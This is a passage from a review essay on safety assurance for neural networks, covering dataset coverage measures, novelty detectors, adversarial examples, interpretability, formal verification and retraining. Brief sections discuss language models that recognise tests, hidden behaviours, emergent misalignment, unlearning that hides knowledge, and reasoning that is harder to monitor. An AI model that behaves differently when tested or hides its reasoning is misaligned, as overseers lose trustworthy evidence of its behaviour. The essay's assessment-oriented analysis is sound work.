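The other measure they adopted is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If condition x has a share P(x) in the target and Q(x) in the dataset, the divergence is

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero when the two match. Stefani and colleagues suggest calling a value below 0.05 "excellent", one from 0.05 to 0.15 "good", and one of 0.5 or more a "fail", while stressing that these are not regulatory limits. If a condition is missing from the dataset altogether, they give it a share of one in a million to keep the result finite. Here is how their scale would rate three imaginary datasets:

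| Target | Dataset | Divergence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% clear, 20% rain, 10% fog | 80% clear, 18% rain, 2% fog | 0.09 | Good |
| 70% clear, 20% rain, 10% fog | 80% clear, 20% rain, no fog | 1.06 | Fail |
| 99% no snow, 1% snow | No snow at all | 0.08 | Good |

The measure detects when a common condition is completely absent. But the first dataset has only a fifth of the fog it should have, and the third has no examples of a condition that will occur in one in every hundred cases. Both count as "good" because the divergence weights each condition by how common it is, regardless of how dangerous it is. An assessor would need to set a separate minimum for each hazardous condition.

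The method also checks only one parameter at a time. A dataset could have the right shares of night scenes and rain, yet contain no rain at night. Stefani and colleagues leave this to a separate check that the data include every pair of values. With 10 parameters of 5 values each, there are 1,125 pairs to cover but nearly 10 million full combinations, so a dataset could contain every pair and still have no child in dark clothing on a wet road at night. Neither check covers factors that nobody listed as parameters.

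The claim that data are part of the program has held up well. The complaint about a lack of tests is now only partly true, because developers can measure whether a dataset matches a description of the operating conditions. They still have no general way to show that the description is right or that a network trained on matching data will be safe.

### Why density estimates failed on images

If some conditions will always be missing from the training data, it makes sense to detect them while the network is in use. Bishop's method did this by estimating how densely the training data are packed around a new input. Deep generative models learn to produce new examples resembling their training data, and several types can also calculate or approximate a density for any image. They therefore seemed to make this approach practical for images.

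Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this and got the opposite of what they expected. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means that the model rates an image as more likely:

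| Images given to the model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs used in training | 3.386 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model gave the average house-number image a log-likelihood about 3,000 bits higher than the average training photograph. A system that rejected low-likelihood images would have accepted the house numbers and rejected photographs of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs higher likelihoods.

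This is partly because the two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around that average. Suppose a model fits a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 to its training data. If foreign data have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5, they tend to lie closer to the peak and get a higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that making an image greyer raised its density, and images of a single colour got the highest densities.

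When data have many dimensions, the most likely images normally look nothing like the training data. In a bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions, nearly every example lies about 55 standard deviations from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but so little of the space is near it that almost no examples fall there. Bishop's approach works better with a few sensor readings, where the densest region also contains most of the examples.

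An obvious fix is to reject images whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tried a test of this kind, which also failed in some cases. Under a model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had more typical densities than new faces did. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) found that models like Glow rank images mainly by how complex they are, and hardly at all by what they show.

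A better density model would not necessarily fix this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with one variable. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the exact density of familiar inputs, −2 and +2 are equally unusual, although +2 is far more likely to be foreign. Under a badly wrong model with its peak far to the left, higher values would rank as more unusual. If we pick one familiar and one foreign input at random, the foreign one ranks as more unusual 86% of the time under the exact density and 92% of the time under the wrong model.

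Whether an input is more likely to have come from outside the training distribution depends on what foreign inputs are like. Density alone ranks inputs correctly only if foreign inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Even then, the ranking depends on the scale of measurement. Readings spread evenly between 1 and 100 have the same density throughout, but their logarithms are 100 times as dense at the top of the range as at the bottom.

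### How well current detectors work

Researchers usually score novelty detectors by the percentage just used, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random foreign input as more unusual than a random familiar one. They call this score AUROC and write it as a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, to detect unfamiliar images. A common method adds noise to an image and measures how well the model restores it, on the assumption that it will restore unfamiliar images badly. But some unfamiliar images are easier to restore than familiar ones. If the training images fall into two groups and the noise hides which group an image came from, the model's best guess is halfway between them, as with Paven's valve positions. The model then restores an unfamiliar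 image that really is halfway between the groups better than it restores the familiar ones. DUO combines the restoration error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal units respond to small changes in the image.

| Familiar images | Foreign images | AUROC, density alone | AUROC, DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.545 | 0.986 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.753 | 1.000 |
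| CIFAR-100 photographs | Celebrity faces | 0.484 | 0.544 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.584 | 0.897 |

The problem that Nalisnick and colleagues found is therefore nearly solved for the pair of datasets that made it famous. But DUO was barely better than guessing when distinguishing faces from the everyday objects in CIFAR-100, and it averaged 0.835 on a separate test with similar-looking collections. A developer who tested DUO only on house numbers would not have discovered these weaker results.

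Detectors that use models trained on both images and text also have the most difficulty with unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an image with the names of the familiar categories and with thousands of unrelated words. When the familiar categories were the 1,000 in the ImageNet collection, it scored 0.967 on very different images and 0.822 on similar ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 17% of the very different images and 65% of the similar ones.

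Rejecting 5% of familiar images, as such a threshold does, would be a problem for a car, because at 10 frames a second it would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. Relaxing the threshold would let through more of the unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. These are probably the unfamiliar images a car will meet most often, since a new type of scooter looks much more like an old one than like a house number.

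Many detectors use the classifier's own confidence or internal features instead of density. Li and colleagues object that training doesn't require a classifier to learn what distinguishes its categories from everything else. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a detector using its features scored only 0.537 at recognising dogs as foreign, because the network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs. Across 14 larger classifiers, detectors based on confidence accepted over 60% of foreign images on average at the 95% threshold. Bigger models did better, but on images close to the familiar categories, performance improved very slowly with size.

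Showing the network foreign examples during training helps it detect unfamiliar inputs later if they are similar to those examples. But in one experiment, this training cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions, such as noisy images. Ideally, a pedestrian detector should keep working in fog, and flagging the fog as unfamiliar is second best.

### Errors on familiar inputs

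Novelty detection also assumes that errors and unfamiliar inputs go together. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this on a widely used object detector, YOLOv8, which found 64.3% of the people in a set of ordinary photographs. They added monitors that reject images on which the detector seems likely to miss someone, each set to reject 5% of the images that were in fact safe. A useful monitor should raise the share of people found in the images that remain:

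| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Three novelty detectors | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's failures | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The novelty detectors hardly helped, because most of the photographs in which the detector missed people were not unusual. The successful monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision model. It had the advantage of learning from examples of the detector's mistakes, while the novelty detectors had seen only images that the detector handled correctly. Some novelty detectors did better than the monitor on sketches and handmade figures, which are unlike the training data.

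Even with the best monitor, the detector missed about 15% of the people in the ordinary photographs that the monitor accepted. However, a monitor can use more information than a single image contains. *TRIM* (2026) tracks a laser-based detector's internal signals over time and recognises missed objects better than an otherwise matched monitor that processes one frame at a time.

The early researchers were right that networks are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. YOLOv8 detected only 29% of the people on average across cartoons, paintings and other unusual images. The early advice to monitor novelty is still reasonable, and Hodge and colleagues include it in their account of how to build a safety case. But novelty is hard to measure when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones, and a low novelty score is weak evidence that the output is correct.

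Language models can also fail on familiar inputs by guessing when they don't have the answer. A question about where an obscure engineer was born is worded like thousands of others, so a novelty detector is unlikely to flag it, even if the model lacks the answer. Tests that count such guesses measure missing knowledge, and a model could do well on them but still handle unusual inputs badly.

### Adversarial examples

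An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The Aston group expected a network to be most reliable close to its training data, but these errors can occur very close to that data.

A single unit can show how this happens. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, one for each number in a small colour image, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker adds 0.01 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each input with a negative weight. Each change raises the weighted sum by only 0.001, but together they raise it by about 3.1. If the sum was −1.5, the logistic function's output rises from 0.18 to 0.83, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

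Random noise of the same size would typically move the sum by about 0.06, because the changes mostly cancel out. So a tester could add noise to an image thousands of times without finding the error that an attacker can calculate from the weights. Deep networks are more complicated than one unit, but attackers can find such errors by applying the calculation that guides training to the image instead of the weights.

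The altered image is only about 0.55 from the original by ordinary measures of distance, while two randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart. A smoothly varying density estimate would therefore rate the original and the altered image as almost equally familiar. Attackers can also target the safeguards. Nalisnick and colleagues mention attacks on generative models, and Zimmermann and colleagues warn that an image designed to fool both YOLOv8 and the general-purpose vision model could get past their monitor.

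Kurd, Kelly and Austin listed sudden jumps in output as a failure mode, so the York researchers anticipated that a small change in the input might have a large effect. The early analyses did not cover the possibility that somebody could search for such changes deliberately. Fischer's failure probability and the later testing arithmetic both weight inputs by how often they occur in service. Alterations this precise are very unlikely to arise by chance, so they add almost nothing to that probability. Once an attacker can choose the inputs, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 under normal conditions no longer limits how often the system will fail.

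### Models that recognise tests

Some recent language models show signs of recognising when someone is testing them. This makes test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use, even if the tests cover the right tasks in the right proportions. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100 real requests but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 9 tests out of 10. Testers would measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

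## Opacity, proof and continued learning in deep networks

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an assessor has a strong reason to look inside it. The York researchers wanted evidence from inside the network, but they thought a typical network's function was spread across its weights in a way nobody could understand, so they built their own networks out of rules. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to work out how ordinary deep networks compute their answers.

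### Reading individual neurons

These researchers naturally start with a single hidden unit, which they call a neuron, and look for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. For years the results were discouraging. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activity into a larger number of simpler features, and studied those instead.

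In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata retrained Inception v1 at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures seem to arise as a neuron's role grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

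A neuron can also seem to represent unrelated concepts because researchers look only at what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, also studied what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about password cracking and for one about the Bible. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

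Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So York was right that a network's function is spread out, but wrong to assume that this makes it unreadable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons work as well as sparse autoencoders for describing in few parts the circuit, or set of units, that produces a particular answer.

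### How well the descriptions predict behaviour

Goodfire's companion study is the most direct test of whether such descriptions are accurate. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one. A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

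These results are good for science but modest for safety. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and its description makes the wrong prediction for 5% of the passages where the neuron fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the description would correctly predict 95 of the 100 firings but also predict nearly 5,000 that don't happen.

Predicting a neuron is also much easier than predicting a model. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised "expert" blocks increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that an analyst could ignore most neurons at any one moment. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models and found that the number of neurons an analyst must keep rises with model size. In the Gemma 3 family,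 the share needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Even when researchers understand a network's neurons, they still have to interpret the connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two components can have a strong connection even if they are never active together on real data. An analyst who read the weights like a program would see a link that appears to matter but does nothing useful. They studied the problem in a single-layer model, which shows how far researchers are from reading the weights of a large one.

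Researchers also risk finding explanations that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper points out that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It calls for researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report its uncertainty. As a simple version of this test, an assessor could ask the developer to apply the same method to an untrained network and show that it finds much less.

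Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. Others are more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The two figures are compatible, since someone can know what most words in a book mean without following its argument.

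### White-box or statistical evidence

York's first criterion required an analyst not only to name the parts of a network but also to connect them to hazards and show that nothing else in the network could outweigh the safe behaviour. Suppose a medical chatbot has a neuron that fires when someone mentions an overdose and makes the model recommend emergency care. Finding that neuron would be useful, but the analyst would also need to know that it fires when the message is misspelt or in Portuguese, and that no combination of other neurons can cancel its effect. The plant's trip rule had two yes-or-no inputs, so an analyst could check all four cases, but there is no such list of cases for the chatbot.

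testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. If a neuron's description comes from ordinary text, there is no guarantee that it will hold in those situations. White-box evidence gathered this way depends on the choice of data, much as a test result does.

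Interpretability is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that examining neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who finds a mechanism that makes a model conceal its mistakes has strong evidence against a safety claim, but an auditor who finds no such mechanism may have missed it.

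Anthropic's interpretability team spent years aiming for a full understanding of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring a model's internal activity.

At Aston, by contrast, Nabney and colleagues considered assessment "necessarily statistical". A safety case usually sets a limit on the probability of failure, and explaining how a network works does not provide that probability. Medicine offers some support for this position, because doctors prescribe some drugs based on trials without knowing exactly how they work.

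Which side has the stronger case depends on whether the tests resemble real use. For a network that reads a few sensors in a stable factory and must fail less than once in 100 demands, an assessor may learn more from a few hundred realistic tests than from any description of its neurons. Statistical evidence is much weaker when the required failure rate is very low, when an attacker chooses the inputs, or when the model can distinguish tests from real use. York's demand for white-box evidence is most reasonable in these cases. But nobody can yet supply that evidence for large models in the form York wanted, so a developer who has neither kind of evidence should not claim that the two together are enough.

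### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Formal verification can check a network on every input in a region, even if no one knows what the neurons mean. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value.

Take a network that sets a valve opening y from a reading x between 0 and 2. It has two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂

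If x is between 0 and 2, then h₁ is also between 0 and 2. The value x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1. From these ranges, h₁ − h₂ is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so the verifier has proved that y is always between −1 and 2. If the equipment is safe as long as y stays below 2.5, this is enough to prove that it is safe for these inputs.

If y must stay below 1.2, the method fails, even though the network is safe. It allows for h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 at the same time, which cannot happen, because h₂ is 1 when x is 2. A verifier can recover the lost information by splitting the region and keeping track of formulas as well as ranges:

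| Range of x | State of the second unit | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Off | x | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | On | x − (x − 1) | Exactly 1 |

So y never exceeds 1, and the stricter requirement holds too. The best current tools combine these two ideas by calculating approximate bounds quickly and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

Splitting also makes proof difficult. With 2 units there are at most 4 combinations of on and off, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these because many units stay on or off throughout a small region. Rosen (2026) explains in *(DNN)^2* that common approximations make the guarantees too conservative, and that an exact formulation that closes this gap is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow.

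### From aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

Researchers first showed in 2017 that proof could work on a realistic safety problem. A group at Stanford University, including Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, extended an SMT solver, a tool that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To prove a rule about a network, the solver searches for an input that breaks it, and the rule holds if no such input exists. *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (decomposition.al, 2017), by a member of an Intel Labs group that sponsored and joined the work, described autonomous driving and flight control as the motivation.

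The test case was a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers and five inputs describing the state of the aircraft. One rule is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not indicate that the way is clear. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of rule and network with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the rule held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47. Someone still has to decide whether each counterexample means that the network is dangerous or that the rule was badly chosen.

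The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on six of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counter-example | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | A safe system stays safe, for all states in a bounded space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
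| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Stable, monotonic or within a set range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | Same answer after changes to pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

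The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's structure and the size of the input region, as well as the size of the network. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network in the table, even though it has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers. The transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly, so they are far simpler than the models people use. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in Goodfire's study, has about 35 billion parameters, around 250 times as many as VGG-16.

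Both early positions on proof were partly right. Nabney and colleagues called a formal proof of correctness "in general impractical", and said the same of conventional software. Such a proof is still impractical if "correctness" means that an image classifier gives the right answer for every image. But proving selected properties, which Aston's guidelines gave little attention, has become practical for many small networks.

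Morgan and Austin were right that a clear specification makes a large difference. Engineers can state rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs have plain meanings. Morgan and Austin were wrong to hope that a network's simplicity would make the proof easy. Although a network performs the same short list of operations for every input, the number of possible combinations of on and off units grows exponentially with the number of units. Proving a property of a network with 300 units in less than two minutes required decades of progress in solvers and computers, as well as new methods designed for networks.

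### What a local proof leaves out

Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all images close to a chosen one. This property is precise, but it covers only a tiny part of the input space and doesn't require the answer to be correct. If a network classifies a photograph of a pedestrian as a signpost, a verifier may be able to prove that it also classifies every slightly altered copy as a signpost.

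Researchers measure accuracy and proof together by counting the test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness. One network in the competition was trained specifically to make proof easier. Its developers had found that it classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but that only 66.0% met both conditions when each pixel could change by up to 2/255. For a version trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%, so the stronger guarantee came with much lower accuracy. Neither guarantee covers a pedestrian who turns around or steps into shadow, because that changes many pixels by much more.

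In another benchmark, safeNLP, the proofs cover only part of the system. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, which a small network uses to recognise, for example, when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The developers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. α,β-CROWN proved that the network gives the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in 662. The proofs do not cover the language model or rewordings that fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

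Some of the benchmarks are more directly about safety. One tests whether a neural controller, a type of network that the Aston project had put off assessing, keeps a small four-rotor drone stable. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems in this benchmark, proving stability in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. However, the proofs rely on a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion. If the approximation is poor in strong wind, the proofs remain valid but provide little evidence that the real drone is stable.

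An assessor also has to trust the verifier. In the competition's main track, one tool produced 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, another produced 58, and α,β-CROWN produced one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was poorly suited to exposing false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI model. Its two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Ladner and colleagues hope verifiers will eventually have to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that an assessor would need to trust only the checker.

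Even a local proof can be useful if the rest of the system accounts for its limits. Guidance from the University of York suggests using verified "safe regions" as guards during operation. When an input falls within one of these regions, the system can use the network's output with more confidence, and otherwise it can switch to a cautious alternative. Such regions might cover most of what a network with five inputs will encounter, but they would cover almost none of the possible inputs to a network that processes camera images.

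### How learning erases approved behaviour

Every proof, test result and description of a neuron applies to one set of weights. York's second criterion required that a network keep its safe behaviour as it learns in service, which is hard to guarantee because of the way networks learn.

Suppose a single unit estimates the pressure in a vessel by adding a temperature reading and a flow reading, each with a weight of 1. An alarm sounds when the estimate is above 0.9. Assessors have approved the case where both readings are 0.5, which correctly gives 1.0 and sets off the alarm. The plant then runs for a month with no flow. The temperature reading is 1 and the true pressure is 0.4, so the unit's estimate of 1.0 is too high. Training on this month's data lowers the temperature weight to 0.4 and leaves the flow weight alone, because the flow was always zero:

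| Weights (temperature, flow) | Estimate for the new case (should be 0.4) | Estimate for the approved case (should be 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After training on new data only: 0.4 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| After training on both cases: 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The unit now handles the new case perfectly, but the alarm no longer sounds in the approved one, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The last row shows that the unit could have handled both cases. It lost the old answer because nothing in the new data required training to preserve it.

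The usual remedies are to mix old examples with the new ones, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or freeze the old weights and train a small addition. Mixing in old examples protects only the behaviour those examples represent. A small addition is easy to remove if it causes trouble, but while active it can change any output, including approved ones.

Shone and Dunlap found that further training of large models tends to reuse functions that neurons already had, which may help explain why its effects can spread. One of the problems they studied is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads it to behave badly in unrelated situations. Nobody has removed the old good behaviour on purpose, and testing only the model's coding would not reveal its bad behaviour elsewhere.

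They also examined methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Later training or an unusual prompt might bring back knowledge that a model seemed to lack when tested. An assessor therefore cannot infer from poor performance on an old task that the model has forgotten it, or from good performance on a new task that nothing else has changed.

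### Frozen weights and approved updates

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to stop the network from learning in service. Aviation has largely done this, as the advice from Timperley's sources and Beca showed. Developers of large language models generally do much the same between releases. A conversation becomes part of the model's input but does not change its weights. When developers train the model further, they release the result as a new version, which they can test first.

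A system's behaviour can change even when its network's weights are frozen. For example, a chatbot that saves notes about a user and reads them in later conversations can come to answer the same question differently. The York criterion concerns the relationship between inputs and outputs, so an assessor would have to treat the notes as an input and test what happens when they are wrong or malicious.

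A frozen network, however, cannot adapt when an engine wears or the factory changes, so the Aston lifecycle made continued validation, and retraining when necessary, part of operation. Retraining a network separately and then approving the result is safer than letting the live system change itself, but only if the approval is thorough, which requires checking more than the average score. Suppose an old network gets 200 out of 10,000 test cases wrong and its replacement gets 100 wrong. If the old network got 50 of those 100 cases right, the update has improved the average while breaking 50 approved behaviours. Reviewers need to examine those 50 cases individually because any one of them could cause an overdose or a missed alarm.

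Statistical evidence has to start again too. Repeating a test of 300 demands every month may be manageable, but a system that needed 30,000 demands and changed every day might never accumulate enough. For small networks, repeating a proof can be quicker. At the competition's limit of 116 seconds per problem, a computer could recheck all 186 ACAS Xu problems in at most six hours after every update, if the rules had not changed.

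For large models, reviewers can compare the old and new versions neuron by neuron, as Shone and Dunlap did to find hidden behaviours that further training had introduced. They also need to check whether the safeguards still work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A safety case that relied on reading the older model's reasoning would be weaker for the newer model, even if the newer model passed all the same tests.

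## Advisory roles and lifecycles in present safety standards

In 2003 Kurd and Kelly explained that neural networks were limited to advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Some deep networks now make safety-relevant decisions that no person checks first. Their developers reached this point without explaining what the weights mean, although researchers at York had wanted that kind of evidence for highly critical uses.

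### Networks that decide without a person

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It uses neural networks to check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the images.

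The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The software detected 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it. If each patient with the disease counts as a demand, the software fails on about one demand in eight, which is too often even for SIL 1. But the disease usually develops slowly, and many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. A patient the software misses should also have another test a year later. If the two results were independent, the software would miss the same patient twice only 1.6% of the time, though an eye that is hard to judge one year may be just as hard the next. The software also rejects poor photographs, and its instructions exclude people who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

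Waymo's cars carry passengers on public roads in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo first tested them with trained drivers on board. To allow driverless service, California required a company to state the conditions in which its cars could operate and to certify that they would not drive autonomously outside them. The company also had to maintain a communication link with each car, and each car had to be able to stop safely on its own if its driving system failed. Waymo's staff can respond remotely to a car's requests for guidance while the driving system continues to control the car.

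Much of the statistical evidence came after the cars began operating without drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so showing with 95% confidence that a car does better would take about 240 million miles without a death. The software would also have to perform equally well throughout those miles.

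The bin lift in HSE's recent survey is a simpler case. The AI can stop the lift when it detects a worker in the danger zone, so a false alarm only wastes time. If the AI misses a worker, that worker is no worse off than without it, as long as nobody has become less careful because of it.

Networks are therefore no longer confined to advisory roles, but Kurd and Kelly were partly right about the reason for the restriction. Developers needed a better safety argument, which they built from trials, limited operating conditions and safeguards around the network. That argument is easiest to make when a mistake has limited consequences or when people already accept a measurable level of risk, as they do with human drivers. It doesn't automatically apply to a reactor's shutdown system, where failures must be so rare that no practical trial would reveal them.

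### AMLAS compared with the early lifecycles

The University of York returned to the problem with a process for deep networks and other kinds of machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages, each ending with a part of the safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation. It mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed.

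| AMLAS stage | What it involves | Closest early steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Giving the network its share of the system's safety requirements | York's preliminary hazard identification |
| Safety requirements | Turning that share into measurable limits | Aston's problem definition, York's functional hazard analysis |
| Data management | Specifying, collecting and checking the data | Aston's data collection and preliminary analysis |
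| Model learning | Training several models and choosing one | Aston's model development, York's dynamic learning |
| Verification | Independently testing or proving each requirement | Paven's model validation |
| Deployment | Testing the whole system and monitoring it in use | Aston's integration, operation and maintenance |

The resemblance does not prove influence. None of AMLAS's 69 references is to the Aston guidelines, Lisboa's review, Rodvold's process or York's own hybrid networks. It does cite Kelly's work on safety arguments, so that influence is clear. Lloyd's Register Foundation helped to fund AMLAS, and Lloyd's Register had funded the Aston project, but this does not show that anyone reused the earlier method.

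#### Scoping and safety requirements

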